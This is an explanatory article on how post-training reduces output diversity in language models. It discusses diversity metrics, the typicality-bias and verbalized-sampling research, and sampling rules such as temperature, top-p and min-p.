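# Prompting and sampling methods for recovering output diversity in aligned language models

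## How aligned models choose their words, and how variety is measured

Output diversity is the variety among a language model's answers to the same request. Chat assistants tend to have little of it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that was asked for a joke about coffee in five separate calls and told the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"

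Assistants of this kind are aligned models. Each began as a base model, a network trained only to predict text from a large corpus, and became an assistant through later stages of training called post-training. Base models give more varied answers, and several research groups have tried to recover that variety without retraining the model. They reword the prompt or change the rule that picks each word, and a few bring in a base model or an outside source of randomness. Other researchers think that the loss happens in training and that only training can repair it.

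### From scores to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the reply so far, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which divides every score and has no effect at its usual value of 1. At that temperature, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, giving the first token 51% and the last 19%. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens it, giving the first token 87%.

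The sampler, the part of the program that chooses tokens, draws one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the reply. The network then computes new scores for the next position, and this repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the reply. Because each draw is random, the same joke is likely to appear five times in a row only if the distributions strongly favor its tokens. For a 15-token joke, the chance of getting it verbatim in all five calls is about 1 in 2,700 if each token has a probability of 90%, and nearly 1 in 2 if each has a probability of 99%.

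The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This distribution over whole answers can be quite different from the distribution over the next token. Suppose a model asked to name a city answers Paris 30% of the time and Tokyo 20%, and otherwise starts with "San" and continues with Diego, Francisco, Antonio, José or Juan, all equally likely. Paris is the most likely answer even though "San" is the most likely first token, because each of the San cities has only a 10% chance.

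The gap matters when someone sharpens a distribution, making the likely outcomes even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales at every position, which in this example raises the San cities from 50% to 66%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling once lowers them to 28%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two operations produce different distributions. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which answers that open with a hard-to-continue token keep 31% under the lower temperature and 21% under whole-answer sharpening. So if training has sharpened the distribution over whole answers, raising the temperature does not necessarily undo it.

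### What post-training does to the distribution

Post-training usually comes in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now from example requests paired with the answers its developers want. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgement with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.

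*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes one branch of Olmo 3, a model family with open weights and open training data. Training for this branch used about 2.3 million worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, some 200,000 preference pairs in DPO, and about 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning.

Reward alone would drive a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that exploits mistakes in the reward model. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

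$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two agree. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares the penalty to an elastic band.

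The KL penalty protects variety only up to a point. The best solution to this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If every decent joke about coffee earned the same reward, the jokes would keep their old proportions. But small differences in reward can greatly change the odds between answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies a joke's odds against another by about 20. One proposed source of such an advantage is typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. DPO derives from the same objective, so the same arithmetic applies.

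RLHF commonly starts from the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, so the penalty also does nothing to restore variety lost in that earlier stage. Some recipes omit the penalty entirely, as in the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.

### Mode collapse, and where to look for variety

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value. Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on a few likely ones although many others are equally acceptable. A model that always names the same city when asked for a random one has collapsed, but one that always names Paris as the capital of France has not, because no other answer is correct. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Most people would not think of Valparaíso first, so the favoured answer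 need not be a common one. The paper also cites a set of stories generated by GPT-4, 59% of which begin with "Once upon a time".

Variety can occur within a single reply as well as across replies. One reply may contain several answers, either because the user asked for a list or because the model offered one unasked. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 replies from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time", and 132 of them were lists of several metaphors.

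The coffee joke illustrates a separate issue, the similarity of one model's answers across repeated calls. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request. They computed how similar the 50 answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, although Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much a threshold of 0.8 shows.

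Different models can also give similar answers. In the same experiment, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same one word for word. People who consult several assistants for different opinions may therefore get fewer than they expect.

A method can increase one kind of variety but not another. Asking for five jokes in one reply may produce five different jokes, but the next call may return the same five. Mixing the outputs of two models adds little variety if both tend to produce the same joke.

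### The measures

Semantic diversity is how far answers differ in meaning. To compute it, researchers pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two such lists serves as the similarity of the two texts. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, semantic diversity is one minus the mean similarity over all pairs:

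$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues give the result as a percentage and count negative similarities as zero. Karouzos and colleagues use the same formula on a scale from 0 to 1, with a different embedding model. The spacing of texts varies between embedding models, so a score from one study does not convert directly into a score from another.

If four of five answers are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them, six of the ten pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have 0.7. The mean similarity is 0.88, so the semantic diversity is 12%. If all five answers differ, with a similarity of 0.7 between any two, the score is 30%. The score is low even without repeats because answers to one prompt share a subject and often a format, which keeps their similarity well above zero. Even a good method is therefore unlikely to score near 100%.

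An average over pairs also has a ceiling problem. Take a large sample that splits evenly into groups with nothing in common. With two groups the average dissimilarity is about 50%, with four about 75%, with eight about 88%: each doubling of the real variety moves the number less. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that goes from 2 to 4 to 8 instead. They borrow from ecology, where the effective number of species in a habitat is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The Vendi score applies this to a table $K$ of the similarities among $n$ answers:

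$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These add up to 1, and one can think of them as the shares of the separate directions in which the answers spread out. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. For the four-and-one sample above it is about 1.35, and for the five different answers about 2.42. Because the Vendi score takes the same similarities as its input, Karouzos and colleagues caution that its agreement with semantic diversity is no independent confirmation.

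Diversity is simpler to measure when one can tell which answers are the same. The entropy of the answers is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, and $e^H$ is the effective number of answers. For five answers, this number is 5 if all of them differ and 1.65 if four are identical. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled each of their metaphors about time by what it compares time to. The effective number was 6.23 over all 750 replies, but 1.86 over the 617 that chose a single metaphor, 85% of which used "river". Most of the apparent variety therefore came from replies that offered a menu of metaphors. An effective number near 2 can come from two equally common answers or, as here, from one dominant answer and some rare ones, so the share of the most common answer is needed too.

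Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide the effective number by the count of all valid answers, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They report this score with validity, the probability that the model gives a valid answer.

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, so a low score means varied wording. Another measure counts the distinct short word sequences in a set of answers and corrects for length. Neither measures variety in meaning, which can fall while lexical diversity rises. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Think model, which reasons before it answers, on creative-writing prompts. From the base model to the Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

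For questions with a known list of valid answers, such as "Name a US state", researchers can measure coverage, the share of valid answers that appear at least once in a given number of samples. A model that returns only California and Texas in 100 tries has a coverage of 4%. Coverage can't fall as more samples are drawn, so researchers have to report the number of samples with it.

Coverage doesn't measure how often a model gives each answer. KL divergence does take frequency into account, by measuring how far the model's distribution of answers is from a reference distribution. Zhang and colleagues build their reference by estimating how often each valid answer occurs in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. A model that named all fifty states equally often would have full coverage but would still diverge from a corpus in which a few states appear far more often than the rest. The corpus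 frequencies are used here to approximate what a base model would say, though the two differ somewhat.

The table applies these measures to the two samples of five, assuming that the question has 20 valid answers and that the reference distribution gives each the same probability.

| Measure | Four identical answers and one other | Five different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 12% | 30% |
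| Vendi score | 1.35 | 2.42 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.65 | 5 |
| Coverage | 10% | 25% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 2.50 | 1.39 |

The same improvement is a 1.8-fold gain by the Vendi score and a threefold gain by the effective number of answers, so a claim that a method doubles diversity means little unless the measure is named. Semantic diversity, lexical diversity and the Vendi score also don't measure how good the answers are. A model that emitted random words would score very well on all three, and Friedman and Dieng advise using their Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

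### What is in dispute

Methods that don't retrain the model can be judged by how much diversity they recover and what drawbacks come with it. The natural comparison is the base model's own level of diversity, though few users would want everything a base model produces. A flatter distribution lets in more nonsense along with more good answers, and a longer prompt takes more computation.

Researchers disagree most sharply on the third question, whether any of this undoes the collapse. Zhang and colleagues hold that aligned models keep much of the base model's variety and that a better prompt can recover it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) says such changes partly work but calls redesigning post-training the more fundamental solution, while Schaeffer and colleagues argue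 that the evidence in *Artificial Hivemind* does not support its call for a remedy in training. A new prompt does not change the weights, so a user who goes back to asking for one joke about coffee should expect to get the mugging joke again. Researchers disagree about whether the new prompt recovers jokes the model had kept in roughly their old proportions or produces a different kind of variety.

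## The case that diversity is suppressed: typicality bias and verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling in October 2025, in a paper that is on the programme of ICML 2026. They argue that the people who rate answers for preference training have a slight bias toward familiar text, and that training amplifies this bias until the model keeps giving the base model's most likely answer. They also argue that the rest of the base model's variety survives in the weights, so a differently worded request can bring it out.

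Earlier explanations of mode collapse mostly blamed the algorithms. Some researchers argued that a single reward model cannot represent people with different tastes, and others argued that the optimisation itself amplifies majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues trace one cause to the preference data instead. If they are right, better algorithms would not be enough, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' taste.

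### From a taste for the familiar to a sharpened distribution

The hypothesis comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge things more likely when examples come to mind easily. They also judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they are less critical of information that fits what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues infer that raters will favour conventional text over equally good but less familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

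To put the bias into a formula, one needs a measure of how typical a text is. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability, on the grounds that a network trained to predict a huge corpus gives high probability to text that resembles the corpus. They then write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

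where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true usefulness, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model, $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters reward usefulness alone.

As the previous section explained, the best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With the biased reward in place of $r$, the typicality term becomes

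$$e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The noise multiplies every answer to the same prompt by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Combining the typicality term with the starting probability gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

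where $\pi^*$ is the best solution and the exponent $\gamma$ stands for $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Among equally useful answers, the exponential factor is the same and also cancels. This leaves the base distribution raised to the power $\gamma$, which is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The exponent sharpens the distribution by shifting probability from less likely answers to more likely ones without changing their order. It acts like a low temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

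Suppose a base model has four equally funny jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.13, 0.01 and almost 0. The effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 1.5. The chance that five separate calls all return the first joke rises from 1% to 49%.

This value of $\gamma$ is only illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.57 from helpfulness ratings, measuring typicality as the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens. For a joke of 15 tokens the sum is 15 times the average, so the same preference for typical text corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only 0.038 in the formula. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, $\gamma$ is then 1.38 and the four jokes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.31,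 0.17 and 0.07, which is not much of a collapse. With a much weaker penalty, such as a $\beta$ of 0.01, $\gamma$ would be 4.8 and the distribution would collapse again. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change, but the size depends on the length of the answers and on $\beta$, which differs between models.

The derivation also simplifies the order of training by using one distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both as the measure of typicality and as the starting point that the KL penalty keeps the model close to. If RLHF starts from the fine-tuned model, as it commonly does, the optimum is that model's distribution multiplied by the usefulness factor and by the base model's distribution raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Typical answers still gain probability, but the result is no longer a sharpened copy of the base model.

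### Evidence that raters have the bias

The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. To predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating, they then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their rewards.

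The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama's probabilities and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of 0.07, so both are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer wins about 41% of the time when its typicality relative to its rival is one standard deviation below average, and about 59% when it is one standard deviation above. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

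HelpSteer's raters favoured typical text by a moderate margin, but some of this preference may not be bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and if the clearer one also tends to be more typical, part of $\alpha$ reflects real usefulness. Length may also confound the result, because neither regression adjusts for it, and the paper mentions that reward models can favour certain lengths and styles.

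A second test covers four more preference datasets and five smaller base models. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure. In 2,500 pairs from each dataset, they counted how often the preferred answer had the higher probability under the base model. If neither typicality bias nor anything else linked preference to probability, this would happen half the time.

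They describe the results as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, although the rates in their chart run from 51.6% to 61.7%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so only the lowest rate is compatible with no effect. This test is weaker evidence than HelpSteer because it does not hold quality fixed, and a preferred answer may be more likely under the base model simply because it is better written. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, so a high rate there is not direct evidence of human taste.

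### Why a different request might help

If an aligned model has collapsed onto its most likely reply, the prompt can still ask for several answers in that reply. When a prompt requests five jokes instead of one, the most likely reply is a set of five, and a typical set does not repeat the same joke five times. The user therefore gets some variety even if the model always returns the same set. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as different prompts collapsing to different modes.

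The verbalized sampling paper distinguishes three levels of prompt. A direct prompt asks for one answer and gets the base model's most likely one. A list prompt asks for several answers but gives the user no reason to choose one over another, so the result is at best a uniform distribution over the list. Verbalized sampling asks for answers with their probabilities, which can in principle reproduce the base model's distribution. For the four coffee jokes, a completely collapsed model with perfect stated probabilities would behave as follows.

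| Request | Reply, the same in every call | Result of choosing one joke from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | A | A 100% |
| List prompt | A, B, C, D | 25% each |
| Verbalized sampling | A (0.4), B (0.3), C (0.2), D (0.1) | A 40%, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% |

An appendix to the paper proves the three claims under several assumptions. The first is that the aligned model has collapsed completely, so that each prompt always produces one fixed reply. Zhang and colleagues call this coarse but reasonable, because repeated samples return the same reply with high probability. In practice, how often replies repeat depends on the request. Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95% of the time when asked to name a US state, but a long reply with several stories is unlikely to repeat word for word. The method relies on this variation, because a second call would add no new answers if the assumption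 held exactly.

The proof also assumes that users pick uniformly at random from a plain list and follow the stated probabilities when there are any. Users can adopt this rule themselves, so the assumption needs no evidence. The proof further assumes that the answers in a list are all different, which is usually easy to check.

The claim about verbalized sampling needs much stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that the list includes as many answers as there are possible answers and that each stated probability equals the base model's. The desired distribution then follows immediately. This shows that a list with probabilities can express the base model's distribution, but whether an aligned model states the correct probabilities is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues add that small errors have a limited effect, since if every stated probability is within 0.05 of the correct value,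 so is the resulting frequency of every answer. But an answer missing from the list can't be sampled, and no list can contain every possible answer to an open-ended prompt such as a request for a joke about coffee.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested the stated probabilities on a request for a US state, since the possible answers can all be listed. It asked each model for every possible answer with its probability, averaged the probabilities over ten replies, and compared them with how often each state's name occurs in the RedPajama corpus. The KL divergence from the corpus frequencies was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A plain list, which weights every state equally, scored 0.44. Direct prompting scored 16.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 14.9 for GPT-4.1 because it left out most states.

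That is a good match, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept on a simple task. But New York is the most frequent name in the corpus, ahead of California, probably because the count includes mentions of the city. If the base model's answers matched the corpus frequencies, sharpening them would make New York the most common answer, but Claude's most common answer was California. A base model asked for a state may well answer California most often too, but we can't confirm this from these counts.

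### The prompt and its variants

The standard prompt asks the model to generate $k$ responses to the user's request, each about a given length, and to return them in JSON with no explanation or extra text. Each entry has a text field for the answer and a probability field for the response's estimated probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, "relative to the full distribution". A shorter version for everyday use is a standing instruction to give five responses to each query, sampled at random, each with a numeric probability.

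To collect $N$ answers, the user makes $N/k$ calls, rounded up. In the creative-writing experiments, $k$ was 5 and $N$ was 30, so each prompt took six calls. For questions with a known set of valid answers, $k$ was 20 and $N$ was 100. Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when $k$ is too large, which is a reason not to request all $N$ answers in a single call. They set the temperature to 0.7 for all methods.

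Some uses need only one answer. In a simulated conversation, for example, the program has to choose one candidate before the next turn. It can pick uniformly or in proportion to the stated probabilities. In the paper's coffee example, the probabilities for the five jokes are 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06, which add up to 0.47. The rest belongs to jokes that are not on the list. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1 gives the first joke a 32% chance and the last a 13% chance, compared with 20% each under a uniform choice.

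Zhang and colleagues tried both rules on dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Two combinations best balanced quality and diversity. In one, the model decided how many candidates to offer and the program picked one uniformly at random. In the other, the prompt asked for five candidates and the program sampled one according to the model's stated probabilities.

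Users can tune diversity by adding an instruction to the prompt that the probability of each response must be below some threshold, such as 0.10, which asks the model for less obvious answers. Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1.0 (no restriction) down to 0.001. On creative tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds generally gave more diverse answers. On questions with limited sets of valid answers, GPT-4.1's coverage was highest at a threshold near 0.1, and thresholds below 0.01 often led models to return nothing. The threshold is a request about the probabilities the model states, and the sampler does not enforce it.

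Verbalized sampling has two main variants. The chain-of-thought variant asks the model to reason step by step before it lists the answers and their probabilities. The multi-turn variant asks for $k$ answers in the first turn of a conversation and $k$ alternatives in each later turn. The model can see its earlier answers and avoid them, which it can't do across separate calls. The multi-turn variant also replaces the probability with a "confidence" score for how typical a response is.

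How the number is defined seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues compared seven definitions, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (which is lower for more likely text), and none had a significant overall advantage. This is a little hard to reconcile with the theory that the method's value comes from accurate probabilities, since some definitions are presumably much easier for a model to estimate than others.

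In the proof, verbalized sampling differs from a list prompt because it chooses an answer using the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' tests don't include that step. In the creative-writing tests, they kept all the answers and measured how much the answers differed. On the questions with known answers, they counted how often each answer appeared. Any advantage over a list prompt in these tests must therefore come from a change in which answers the model writes, and the proof doesn't cover that effect.

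### Whether the bias is the main cause

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give typicality bias "a central role" in mode collapse, but in the body of the paper they more cautiously call it one pervasive cause. The paper also says that biased preference data may still drive collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, while a blog post by Zhang, Yu and colleagues on the same work says that it will. Later papers have repeated the causal claim. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, credits the work with identifying the bias as "a root cause of mode collapse".

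A positive $\alpha$ in the preference data means that raters favour typical text, and the derivation then implies some sharpening, but this does not establish what share of the observed collapse comes from that bias. Small differences in true usefulness can also concentrate the distribution when $\beta$ is low, even if $\alpha$ is zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) identifies a cause in the training objective itself.

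Preference ratings can't cause diversity losses that occur before a model learns from them, so measuring diversity after each training stage can help estimate their share of the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of poems by Tulu 3, a family of open models with a released checkpoint for each stage. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total loss therefore occurred before preference training.

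Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They told models to draw an answer from a given distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For OLMo 2, another open model family, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training with DPO increased the error most, but only slightly more than supervised fine-tuning did.

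They also tested Mistral 7B v0.3, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Its error rose from 0.20 in the base version to 0.45 in the tuned one, a larger increase than in Llama 3.1 8B, which went through RLHF. Typicality bias in preference ratings does not explain this case.

Not all the evidence on timing agrees. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, as the theory predicts. Defenders of the theory could also plausibly argue that the people who write or select examples for supervised fine-tuning have the same taste for the familiar, but that would be a different mechanism. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward or KL penalty, so the formula for $\gamma$ does not apply, and the tests on preference pairs are not evidence for this mechanism.

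The theory also predicts that a collapsed model will give its base model's most likely answer. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of calls, and for a number from 1 to 10 it answered 7 in 97%. Both numbers are familiar choices, so these results fit the prediction well. GPT-5.5's tendency to name Valparaíso as a random city is harder to explain by typicality bias, unless its base model also favours that city.

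A direct test would be to train two models with the same algorithm, one on ordinary preference data and one on data corrected for typicality, and compare their diversity. Zhang and colleagues mention correcting reward models as future work. Until someone runs such an experiment, typicality bias is best regarded as contributing to the loss of diversity by an unknown amount.

### Whether the prompt's success supports the theory

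Verbalized sampling could work even if typicality bias did not cause the loss of diversity, so its success does not confirm the theory that led to it. Any process that sharpens the distribution over replies would leave the most likely list more varied than the most likely single answer. The advice to the user would be the same whether the cause is typicality bias, the training objective or supervised fine-tuning.

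Jang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on a theory of collapse. They suggest that describing a distribution in one reply is easier than drawing independent samples from it. A model that writes several answers in one reply can take the earlier ones into account, but in separate calls it has to produce randomness without access to its previous answers. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same gap in a small Qwen model. The model could correctly state the type and parameters of most distributions it was given, but it gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin specified to land heads 0.5% of the time.

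Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten kinds of prompt for the same set of target distributions. Eight asked for one answer per call, with aids such as step-by-step reasoning or a warning about bias, and their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, one as a list of examples and the other as probabilities in JSON. Both had an average error of 0.03.

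The equal scores matter because Zhang and colleagues argue in their proof that a list prompt can give a uniform distribution at best, which holds only if all the items in the list are different. A list that contains A seven times and B three times expresses a 70/30 split without stated probabilities. Repeating items is of little use for jokes, but for simulated survey answers or coin flips it lets an ordinary list express a non-uniform distribution, which the proof treats as possible only with verbalized sampling. These tests also gave the target distribution in the prompt, so they measure whether a model can express a distribution it has been given, not whether it can recover one from pretraining.

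The two accounts make different predictions about proportions. If the prompt uncovers the base model's distribution, the answers' frequencies or stated probabilities should roughly match how often the base model gives them. If it only makes variety easier to produce, the answers will vary but need not follow those proportions. The test with US states fits the first account, but it covers a single question, and a model could also give California and Texas larger numbers because it has learned that those states are large and famous.

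## The case for changing the sampler: temperature, top-p and min-p

A model that answers California 95% of the time when asked for a US state still gives one of the other forty-nine 5% of the time. People who work on samplers reason that if the alternatives are still in the distribution, a better rule for drawing tokens could reach them without changing the prompt or the weights. Changing the sampler adds almost no computation, because the network scores every token anyway. It can also be combined with a change of prompt. For example, a user can raise the temperature and also ask the model to state probabilities.

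But the remainder can be very small. When a $\gamma$ of 6.7 sharpened the distribution over the four coffee jokes in the previous section, the fourth joke's probability fell from 10% to 0.008%, or about one call in 12,500. The case for changing the sampler therefore depends on finding a rule that makes such answers common again without producing nonsense.

### Four rules for drawing a token

Dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. This keeps the tokens in the same order and never reduces a probability to zero. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

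Top-k, top-p and min-p are truncation rules. Each keeps a set $S$ of tokens, discards the rest, and rescales what is left:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

The rules differ in how they choose $S$. With the tokens numbered from most to least likely, the three sets are

$$S_{\text{top-}k} = \{1, \dots, k\}$$

$$S_{\text{top-}p} = \{1, \dots, m\}, \quad \text{where } m \text{ is the smallest number with } \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge p$$

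$$S_{\text{min-}p} = \{\, i : p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot p_1 \,\}$$

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however the probability is spread. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. Min-p keeps each token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely token, so a setting of 0.1 keeps tokens at least a tenth as likely. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommend settings between 0.05 and 0.1. They acknowledge that contrastive decoding, a 2023 method that combines the predictions of two models, already contained the same cutoff.

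For example, five tokens might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.09, so only the first token stays. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.614, 0.145, 0.112, 0.065 and 0.065. If min-p follows, the cutoff is about 0.061, so all five tokens stay.

| Rule | Tokens kept at temperature 1 | Tokens kept at temperature 2, truncating afterwards |
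|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 5 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

### Temperature first or truncation first

If the program truncates before it applies the temperature, min-p removes every token except the first, which then has a probability of 100% at any temperature, whether $\tau$ is 1 or 5. If it applies the temperature first, the effective number of tokens rises from 1.6 to 3.3.

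A short calculation shows what min-p does after a temperature. The temperature raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $1/\tau$, so a token survives if its original probability satisfies

$$\frac{p_i}{p_1} \ge p_{\text{base}}^{\,\tau}$$

A min-p setting of 0.1 becomes much more lenient as the temperature rises. At temperature 1, a token is kept if its probability before temperature scaling is at least 10% of the most likely token's. That threshold falls to 1% at temperature 2 and 0.1% at temperature 3.

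Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. Nguyen and colleagues report in an appendix that Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library, applied temperature after truncation, while vLLM, another program for running models, applied it before. In their main text, however, they describe both programs as truncating last, which contradicts the appendix. Two people using identical settings in programs with different orders could get quite different output.

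Truncation alone cannot add variety. It removes tokens and redistributes their probability proportionally among the rest, so the effective number of tokens at a position can only fall, and no new answer becomes possible. Truncation helps by making a high temperature usable. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 100,000 tokens that make no sense after the current text, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Together they have a harmless 0.1% of the probability. At a temperature of 2 they have about 87%, because there are so many of them and flattening raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

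Top-p works badly here because the five sensible tokens now account for only 13% of the total probability. At a setting of 0.9, it has to keep about 88,000 of the senseless tokens to reach its target. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the five sensible ones. The min-p paper illustrates the same effect with a sentence that defines a rainbow by the refraction of light. The word "light" has a probability of 98% at temperature 1 and 34% at temperature 3. Top-p raises the latter only to 38%, but min-p raises it to 81% and gives the rest to "sunlight".

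### What temperature could undo in theory

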